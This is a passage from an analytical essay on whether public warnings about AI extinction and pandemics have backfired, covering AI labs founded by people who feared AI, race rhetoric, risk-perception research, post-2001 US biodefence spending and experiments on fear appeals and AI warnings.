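People similarly complain that those who warned about superhuman AI helped to inspire and fund the companies now trying to build it. Some of those companies' founders have said much the same. However, the people making this complaint don't usually accuse anyone of wanting to cause a catastrophe.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The next year he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first people to argue at length that AI could wipe out humanity, had co-founded.

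Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

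Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said its founders expected AI to have an impact like the industrial revolution's, but added, "we aren't confident it will go well". It argued that some safety research requires the most capable models, which gave it a reason to build them. Yudkowsky's essays had helped convince Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, that AI was dangerous. Tallinn backed DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first round of investment.

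We shouldn't take all of this at face value. Altman's tweet was partly a jibe at a critic who wanted companies like his to stop, and any founder looks better if he went into business to protect humanity. His email to Musk is better evidence because it was private and became public only through their later litigation. But Musk was rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his support, so he may, like Ishii, have chosen the argument to suit the listener.

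The email does show how a sincere warning about AI can have the opposite of its intended effect. Zawahiri was interested in germ weapons because they were dangerous, whereas Altman presented AI's danger as a reason for careful people to build it before careless ones did. Someone who believes that a technology is dangerous and that nobody can stop it may decide that starting a company to build it is the responsible choice.

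One objection is that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway. Several steps toward it did not depend on warnings about extinction. Hassabis had been interested in AI since he was a teenager writing computer games, and he described DeepMind's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google started its own deep-learning group in 2011. In late 2012 it outbid Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind for a tiny company formed by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose program had just won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers at Google were trying to improve machine translation when they published the transformer, the design on which modern chatbots are based, in 2017.

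OpenAI has said that, as a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and billions more later, probably not because it feared extinction. Investors and donors who were worried about extinction probably mattered most at the beginning, when few other people would pay for something so speculative.

Earlier warnings may therefore have affected the timing of the investment boom. Google had capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it had been slow to offer them to the public. Without OpenAI, the boom might have come a few months or years later. This complicates the explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry, because OpenAI was itself partly a result of earlier worry.

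Based on this evidence, I think the warnings had some influence on who built advanced AI, and perhaps on how soon, but not on whether anyone built it. That influence may have done some good, because if people who feared AI had stayed out of the business, the leading companies might have belonged to people who had never thought about the danger.

### Talk of a race

In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China announced that it meant to lead by 2030. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is risky even if no race is under way, because it makes rivals look like threats and makes careful discussion of safety harder. An actual race would also give developers a reason to cut corners and could increase the risk of conflict. They suggest describing AI as a shared project from which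 everyone could benefit.

Talk of a race can start one. Suppose two laboratories are each willing to spend a year testing a new system, as long as the other does the same. One of them reads a false report that its rival is racing ahead, and cuts its testing to three months. The rival notices and cuts its own testing too.

Warnings about AI can encourage a race to build it, because anyone who says that the first powerful system could take control of the world also tells ambitious readers how much they might gain by owning it. But much of the talk about a race comes from people with aims other than warning the public, such as officials who want bigger budgets or executives who oppose regulation. Companies and armies also had good reasons to compete without such talk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the risks of the rhetoric but didn't measure whether it had changed anyone's behaviour. And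 if a race is under way, voters can hardly ask their governments to slow it down unless somebody tells them about it.

The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the physicist Leo Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build one. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American project, although Germany never came close. Szilard's warning was private, so keeping the subject out of the newspapers would not have prevented the letter. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls independently worked out in early 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and British scientists soon pressed the Americans to hurry. The United States might well have built the bomb without Szilard, perhaps a little later.

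## How can public discussion put the wrong risks first?

A warning can do harm even if no terrorist or ambitious founder hears it, because it can persuade a government to spend money on the wrong danger. Researchers have described several ways the attention a risk gets can become out of proportion to its size. Some involve how a person judges danger, and others involve how fear spreads between people and eventually fades.

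### Judging a danger by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. A typical English text has about twice as many words with K as the third letter as words with K as the first. But when asked in an experiment which was more common, most people chose the first, because it is easier to think of "kitchen" than "acknowledge".

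The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, and news coverage constantly makes rare events memorable. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) gives an average of 36,000 American deaths a year from influenza between 1977 and 1999. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people but are much easier to picture.

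The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) writes in *Probability Neglect* that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which some people imagined a chance of losing $20 and others a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the typical amount people would pay to avoid losing the money rose from $1 to $18, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

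Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found that people who had read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause would pay no more to remove a risk of it than to remove a risk one-tenth as large. The payments were hypothetical and the harms fairly small, so the result is only suggestive about pandemics. But a finance minister who thought this way would spend as much on a one-in-a-million attack as on a one-in-a-thousand attack if both sounded equally horrible.

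Both habits can also lead people to ignore a large risk. If nobody can remember an example and no image stirs any feeling, people may treat a small probability as zero. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, thinks availability can be a remedy, because people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of cases that went wrong. But if a government has forgotten the 1918 pandemic, a vivid story that prompts it to act may also cause it to overreact.

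### How alarm spreads and fades

In a 1999 article, the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described how a fear can reinforce itself, a process they called an availability cascade. Somebody publicly calls something dangerous, and other people, who know little about it, take the claim as evidence and repeat it. The more often they repeat it, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems. Some people still have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Campaigners, politicians and companies that understand the process can start it deliberately.

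One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers had built beside an old chemical dump. Residents' protests became national news in 1978. The government moved families out, and in 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents' health had never justified the alarm.

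In 1987, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared about 30 environmental problems and concluded that, overall, the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's own risk estimates. The agency spent a great deal of effort on hazardous waste sites, which the staff judged to be a moderate or low risk. It spent little on radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, which the staff ranked among the larger risks.

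A cascade can also spread alarm about a real danger. Chemicals were seeping into basements at Love Canal, and officials might have done much less if the residents had been quieter.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader account, the social amplification of risk. They compared news of a danger to a signal that passes through stations such as scientists, reporters, officials and neighbours. Each station strengthens some parts of the signal and weakens others. People then act on the version they receive, and their reactions cause further harm.

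A radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987 fits this account well. It killed four people, but more than 100,000 queued for contamination checks, and buyers elsewhere shunned the region's farm produce. The same process can also reduce the attention a risk gets. Radon and smoking kill people one at a time, often after decades, so they rarely produce an event for reporters to cover.

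In 1972, writing about pollution, the political scientist Anthony Downs described how public attention rises and fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first few people outside a circle of experts notice the problem, even though conditions may be at their worst. Then an event alarms the public, which enthusiastically assumes that a solution is close. People gradually learn how much the solution would cost, and they lose interest. In the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention, but the offices and programmes set up during the enthusiasm usually survive.

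Coverage of AI may be going through several such cycles at once. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports of AI harms into 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety. Some themes' share of the coverage has grown, while that of others has shrunk or fluctuated. The harms may also have changed, so a shrinking share does not prove that the press lost interest.

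### American biodefence after 2001

In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly warned the Bush administration that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, that senior officials were too preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq to take a terrorist group seriously. The overreaction to the September 11 attacks therefore came after officials had neglected the risk.

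The anthrax letters arrived weeks after September 11 and contained slogans such as "Death to America." President Bush took them as a sign that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction on American soil. The CIA then learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who sketched a bomb for him. Vice President Cheney began to travel with a full biohazard suit. But if the FBI was right to blame Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, people had drawn the wrong conclusion about foreign terrorists from the letters.

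Bergen counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq among the results, since officials feared that Saddam Hussein, who in fact had no such weapons, might give them to al-Qaeda. Biodefence budgets do not include the deaths of about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members in the invasion and the civil war that followed.

The biodefence budget grew very fast. According to Leitenberg, the federal government spent about $150 million a year in 1996 and 1997, and $414 million in 2001. By 2005, civilian spending was an estimated $7.5 billion, about 18 times the 2001 figure. Spending was unusually high that year, partly because it included money for several years of stockpile purchases, and it fell to $4.2 billion in 2006. Leitenberg's publisher, an institute at the US Army War College, noted in a foreword that the government had responded without "virtually any threat analysis".

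Leitenberg accepted that the country needed some of this, but he argued that officials and their advisers had greatly exaggerated the threat. They had begun to say "bioterrorism" instead of "biological weapons", which made it easy to credit small groups with abilities that only large state programmes had ever had. Official exercises then built on the mistake. The designers of Dark Winter assumed a disease that spread three times as readily as the historical average. Other exercises went further, leaving participants almost no way to contain the outbreak.

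The planners of Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, assumed that an al-Qaeda splinter group had produced a weapon far beyond the group's known abilities. Leitenberg knew of no press report that questioned this assumption, and a *Washington Post* columnist called the scenario "eminently plausible". In Kasperson's terms, every station strengthened the signal. That January, the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, told the World Economic Forum that a biological attack was "inevitable" within ten years. A working group convened by the CIA and the RAND Corporation had just listed ten future threats to the United States, and a biological attack by terrorists was not among them.

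Meanwhile, preparation for a natural pandemic went slowly. Congress's investigators had told the health department in 2000 to finish its plan for pandemic influenza, but the plan was still a draft in 2005. National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants for research on six bacteria considered likely weapons rose from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 in 2001–2004. Over a slightly different period, grants for work on other microbes fell by 20% to 50%. Even Anthony Fauci, whose institute ran much of this research, said in February 2005 that an influenza pandemic was the greater threat.

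More than 700 scientists complained about the shift in an open letter that year. Fauci and the head of NIH, Elias Zerhouni, replied that Congress had provided the biodefence money as additional funding, and that the microbiologists who wanted it would not otherwise have received it. If they were right, biodefence did not take money from tuberculosis research, although Congress could still have found a better use for the additional money.

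The security analyst Gerald Epstein gave Congress a different answer in 2005. He argued that defences take years to build, so they have to be designed for future terrorists, and that the spread of biotechnology would "inevitably" put weapons within their reach. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" might mean much longer than several years.

Epstein's argument looks stronger now than it did then. Bergen agrees that terrorists produced only crude weapons in the two decades after 2003. The Islamic State failed to build an effective weapon of mass destruction even when it ruled more people than live in New York City. But Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may soon lower the barriers. That doesn't justify the spending of 2005, because much of it went to products that expire within a few years.

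### Wasted money or unused insurance?

Supporters of the spending also point out that some of it later helped against natural disease. Mpox is probably the clearest case. The United States had paid to develop a vaccine in case of a smallpox attack, and it also worked against mpox, which spread to dozens of countries in 2022. However, the national stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses when the outbreak began, because millions of older doses had expired. Researchers reported in 2024 that a smallpox drug from the same stockpile healed patients' mpox sores no faster than a placebo in a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

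Leitenberg had already rejected this kind of defence, arguing that a government can always get such a by-product for a fraction of the price by paying for it directly. That is true if people know what they will need. But hardly anyone in 2005 would have voted for a large mpox programme, so money that happened to cover a related disease had some value as insurance.

The absence of a mass biological attack since 2001 doesn't show that the government wasted the money it spent preparing for one, just as a household whose home never burns down hasn't wasted its insurance premiums. Suppose one adviser put the chance of such an attack at 1% a year, and another at 0.1%. The chance of twenty years without an attack would be 82% if the first adviser was right and 98% if the second was, so the absence of an attack barely helps us choose between them. It is much stronger evidence against Frist's prediction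 that an attack was inevitable within ten years. If "inevitable" means at least a 90% chance, the chance of a decade without an attack was at most 10%.

To identify misallocation, we have to compare actual spending with what a well-informed government would have spent at the time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that spending $5 billion a year on biodefence would save 500,000 lives if a mass attack came, while spending the same money on influenza and ordinary public health would save 5,000 lives every year. Biodefence would then save more lives on average only if the chance of an attack were above 1% a year. The first billion probably does far more good than the fifth, so the government could have been right to increase the budget a great deal but wrong to multiply it by 18.

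When the FBI named Ivins in 2008, the best evidence that foreign terrorists could make such a weapon disappeared. A single insider who could make one was also a danger, but called for different spending, such as on closer supervision of laboratories. Civilian biodefence still went on costing billions of dollars a year, as Downs would have predicted.

The strongest evidence of misallocation comes from choices within a single budget. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million for most of the previous decade. Officials had never replaced most of the masks they gave out during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and hospitals ran short in 2020. This choice was questionable even before 2020, because masks would have been useful in almost any outbreak of a respiratory disease, natural or deliberate.

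### How much AI coverage is about extinction?

Sensational stories of killer robots and human extinction are less common in AI coverage than critics' frequent complaints suggest, according to several groups of researchers who have counted them.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise every harm the articles described, and two of them sorted a random sample of 1,060 summaries by hand. Of these, 38 (about 3.6%) concerned existential risk and 140 concerned economic harm.

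The language model sorted the rest, and found existential risk in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that described any harm. This figure is higher partly because one article can describe several harms. The model also overcounted, since about a quarter of the items it labelled existential in the hand-sorted sample were something else. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of the full collection of 42,853 articles, most of which described no harm. About half of the articles that described harms covered "societal" ones, such as lost jobs and political deception, while only 1.9% covered environmental harm.

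Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a different classification for six countries and found that AI safety and system failures were again not among the leading topics. When left-leaning American outlets covered this topic, they tended to write about unreliable products, such as chatbots with weak safeguards, whereas right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control.

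Other studies also find little sign that the press is obsessed with doom. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which described coverage as largely positive and focused on economics. *Disappointment or hype*, a study of three leading American newspapers, finds a more cautious tone, but mainly about everyday uses and current effects. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers that likewise found the reporting more critical than people had assumed.

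Some of the negativity in AI news stories may have little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to identify the implied lesson of articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but adjusting for how negative each story was reduced the gap to 5 points. About a third of North American AI stories were negative, compared with about 41% of the comparison stories on other subjects. However, a story may be negative because it describes a danger from AI, so the adjustment may remove some of the concern the paper was meant to measure.

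These counts are a limited test of sensationalism because a passing mention of extinction counts the same as a lurid front page. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, readers may remember the front page and forget a hundred articles about copyright. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues also leave out articles behind paywalls, and their data end in 2024. The counts also can't show whether extinction gets too much space, because the right amount depends on how large the danger is, and 7% of articles would be far too many if there were no danger but perhaps too few if there were a 5% chance of everyone being killed.

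### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

Some critics argue that AI executives who warn that their product could end the world are also advertising its power. But Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel, takes today's fears about AI and biological weapons more seriously than those of 2001 because it is "AI industry leaders, not politicians, who are sounding the alarm".

His reasoning would be sound if such warnings clearly hurt AI companies, the way admitting that smoking causes cancer hurts a cigarette maker. But an AI company may benefit, because an investor who hears that a system might one day outsmart humans could reasonably conclude that it will also do office work well.

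Alarm can attract a lot of attention, as OpenAI learned early. In February 2019 it announced that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The decision made headlines around the world. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, though the headlines don't prove that it did. OpenAI released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

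Companies may also hope to influence regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. A rich company could afford to comply with such a rule more easily than a small rival could. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. A company gives up little by calling for future controls on future systems, so its warnings are more convincing when it also accepts rules that would limit its business now.

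Marketing doesn't explain well, though, why people began to talk about extinction. Legg and Altman both wrote or spoke about the danger years before they had a chatbot to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. That May, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, but so did hundreds of professors who had no such company to promote.

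There is also little sign that talking about risk wins companies better press. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-measurement firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI companies and OpenAI 22%. It also found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it much more favourable coverage than its competitors. In *Disappointment or hype*, articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers, which suggests that companies mostly promote their products by praising them.

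Neither finding rules out a benefit. Anthropic may care more about impressing investors, business customers and the researchers it wants to hire than about favourable newspaper coverage. A better test would be to show investors the same company's plans with and without a warning about extinction, and ask how much they would invest. Even if the warning raised more money, it could be sincere. Someone who distrusts the executives can listen instead to researchers who don't stand to profit, many of whom are also worried.

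## Do warnings about AI or pandemics change what people believe and support?

For more than 60 years, psychologists have been testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to persuade people to follow the message's advice. Most of these messages were about topics such as smoking, road safety and vaccination. Warnings about AI or a future pandemic often take the same form, but few experiments have tested them, and most of those measured beliefs rather than support for any policy.

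### What frightening messages do

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. In each study, some people received a frightening message and others received a milder one or none, and researchers then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, frightening messages moved people toward the messages' advice, with an effect size of *d* = 0.29. This means the average for people who received a frightening message was 0.29 standard deviations closer to the advice than the comparison group's average. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message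 had no effect.

Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they also told people that they could do something about the danger, or that doing it would work (0.43 with such a statement, 0.21 without). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired, although some theorists had predicted that they would without this reassurance. They also found no benefit in using a very frightening message instead of a moderately frightening one, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

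Not everyone accepts this favourable verdict. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics say that frightened people become defensive and that fear appeals work only in rare cases. Fear appeals may also change people's intentions without changing their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, and adding a fear appeal did not change how many got vaccinated.

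These findings may not carry over to catastrophic risks. Of the 248 samples, 202 received messages about health, where people who hear a warning can usually reduce their own danger, as smokers lower their risk of cancer by quitting. Someone who signs a petition about pandemics barely changes her own risk of dying in one, so a campaigner can't honestly tell her that signing will make her much safer.

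Health warnings can also make the danger personal. One message about breast cancer gave the share of women who would develop it and then added, "You also run that risk!" Messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour when they stressed both how severe a danger was and how likely the listener was to suffer it. Those that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Many warnings about extinction stress only severity.

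In a tiny 1965 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, men's attitudes moved strongly towards a message's advice when the threat it described was to their families, hardly moved when the threat was to the nation, and moved away from the advice when the threat was to the men themselves. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so the pattern could easily be chance.

Most of the evidence also concerns immediate reactions. In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the day people received the message.

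### Experiments with AI warnings

Some of the best experimental evidence on AI warnings comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to test whether people see AI differently after reading about how it "thinks" or "makes decisions". Between January and May 2026, the researchers paid Americans to answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answer more questions. They randomly assigned 718 of the people in their final sample to packets that described either chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without this humanlike language.

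Another 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Hou and colleagues included these excerpts to check that a single reading session could change anyone's answers at all. The warnings substantially changed readers' views, while humanlike language had little or no effect.

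The readers had unusually good reasons to pay attention. They received $16.50 each, and Hou and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test. Most people who see a warning in the news skim it or scroll past. The researchers also asked their questions right after the reading, and asked about beliefs, such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works, rather than support for particular laws. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in their experiments that even a headline can raise concern about an AI catastrophe, but that doesn't mean the concern lasts.

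Experts' views seem harder to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention existential risk.

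The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried, but the change could have been due to chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the *Wired* article. Some readers objected to the reasoning, and one complained that the reading extended a trend on a graph as if nothing could interrupt it.

This isn't strong evidence that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading. If a warning had moved them by 0.29, the average for fear appeals, a comparison of two groups this small would usually have missed it. On one important question, many also couldn't have become much more concerned, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks, so many could still have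 changed their minds.

Field suspects some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. "Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the term fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Also, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we might have expected the readings to help more, though they took less than five minutes to read.

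### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speak at Harvard University. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions at the end.

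*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 audience members to the same questions before and after the event. One question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely without outside interference. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

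Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it, a split too uneven to be explained by chance. The largest changes were among the 15 people who had heard or read only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. The average rose by 3 points among the 32 people who had read a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

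Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the objections that Kestin raised. But two people are too few to need an explanation, and experts have a simpler reason to change their minds less. They had probably heard most of the argument before, and hearing an argument again gives you less reason to change your mind. So we can't tell from their answers whether the argument is good.

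People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The paper reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the shift look larger than it was.

The audience was also unusual. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, and their median answer was 5%. That question didn't ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded, which may explain part of the gap. But people who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more open to its message than most people, and even the newcomers had chosen to be there.

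The study had no control group, such as an audience surveyed before and after an unrelated lecture, so we don't know how much answers drift when people give them twice in an evening. Some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Forty others answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they found Soares unconvincing. Soares was also both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. A replication by people with no stake in the book would be stronger evidence, though his involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong.

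The event also increased support, in a weak sense. The share of the 89 who strongly agreed with the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But agreeing with the statement doesn't commit anyone to action, and 70% of American voters had agreed with it in a July 2023 poll.

### Which warnings do people say they would act on?

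A warning might change people's beliefs without getting them to vote. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, therefore asked people which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI.

Researchers wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages. People who rate messages separately might give nearly all of them top marks.

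Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six.

The method ranks messages against each other but can't measure how effective any of them is. A message about jobs would rank above one about extinction if they persuaded 3% and 2% of readers to sign a petition, and also if they persuaded 60% and 40%. A campaigner could do very well with either message in the second case but wouldn't accomplish much with either in the first.

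One bad message can also lower the score of a theme that has only three. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because people disliked a message that began, "AI was a good therapist". Better writing might have raised the extinction theme's score too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

Their focus groups also give reason to doubt that the winning message, about jobs, would lead people to act politically. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone like that might choose the jobs message 15 times in a row and still respond by retraining rather than writing to Congress.

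The authors are campaigners who recommend talking about everyday harms, and the results favour that strategy. But they also believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological explanations for why the message failed. One, drawn from terror management theory, is that people dismiss the message to defend themselves against reminders of death. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and older research offers little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found support for none of them.

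A more plausible explanation seems to be that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, was able to affect public opinion because everyone knew about Hiroshima and millions of viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about pandemics should have become easier to understand since 2020.

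This is consistent with the finding by Hou and colleagues that warnings of catastrophe change people's views. A person can become convinced that AI might escape human control and still find a threat to her children's safety a better reason to make a phone call.

The policies that worried people ask for also matter. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over everyday harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a broad environmental agenda. But they accept that a government could respond to worried parents only with age limits on chatbots. Those limits would do nothing about a system that escaped its developer's control.

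### How experts talk about the worst pandemics

People who warn about biological catastrophes don't agree on what they are warning about. Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries in 2017 for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and reported the results in *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019). They asked what would count as a global catastrophic biological risk, how to contain one, and how to talk about it persuasively.

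Most of the experts thought first of natural pandemics, such as the influenza of 1918 or the Black Death. Those who followed advances in biotechnology were more worried about engineered diseases, and some argued that no natural pandemic had ever permanently set back humanity. A few would widen the category to include malaria and HIV, which kill enormous numbers of people over many years, or crop diseases. One historian pointed to syphilis in Hawaii, which reduced births for generations. Another expert would call an event existential only if it killed at least 5 billion people, but thought smaller outbreaks were well worth working on because the largest would start small.

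Some of the experts also thought the phrase was unpersuasive. It is hard to translate, and it can divide rich countries from poor ones because it usually leaves out the diseases that already kill people in poor countries. Schoch-Spana and colleagues recommend saying "pandemic" instead. They also advise connecting the danger with current events, describing grave but manageable scenarios and explaining what could be done. They suggest pointing out that better hospitals and faster detection of outbreaks would help immediately, even if no catastrophe occurred.

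The advice to offer solutions is consistent with research on fear appeals. The rest of the advice is mostly informed opinion, because the researchers asked experts what persuades people but didn't test it on the people who needed persuading. Their other evidence comes from interviews with scientists who had warned about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet. Much of the world had assumed that a nuclear war would threaten only the two superpowers, until this research suggested that harvests everywhere were at risk. Critics accused the scientists who spoke out of abandoning their neutrality.

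Saying "pandemic" also has a drawback, because people who picture a bad influenza season may support plenty of flu vaccine and think nothing more is needed. One of the experts warned against treating a catastrophe as a larger version of a routine outbreak, and compared it to preparing for a rainy day in Florida when a major hurricane was coming. Most of the others thought, much as Gregory Lewis does, that the same defences would work for both. Using a familiar word probably helps win support for those shared defences but does little to explain why anyone should spend more on the extreme case.

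### Concern rises more easily than salience

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Those months included both the first boom in chatbots and the one-sentence statement on extinction from AI, so the poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the technology. Prominent warnings continued for the next two years, but the figure in June 2025 was 50%.

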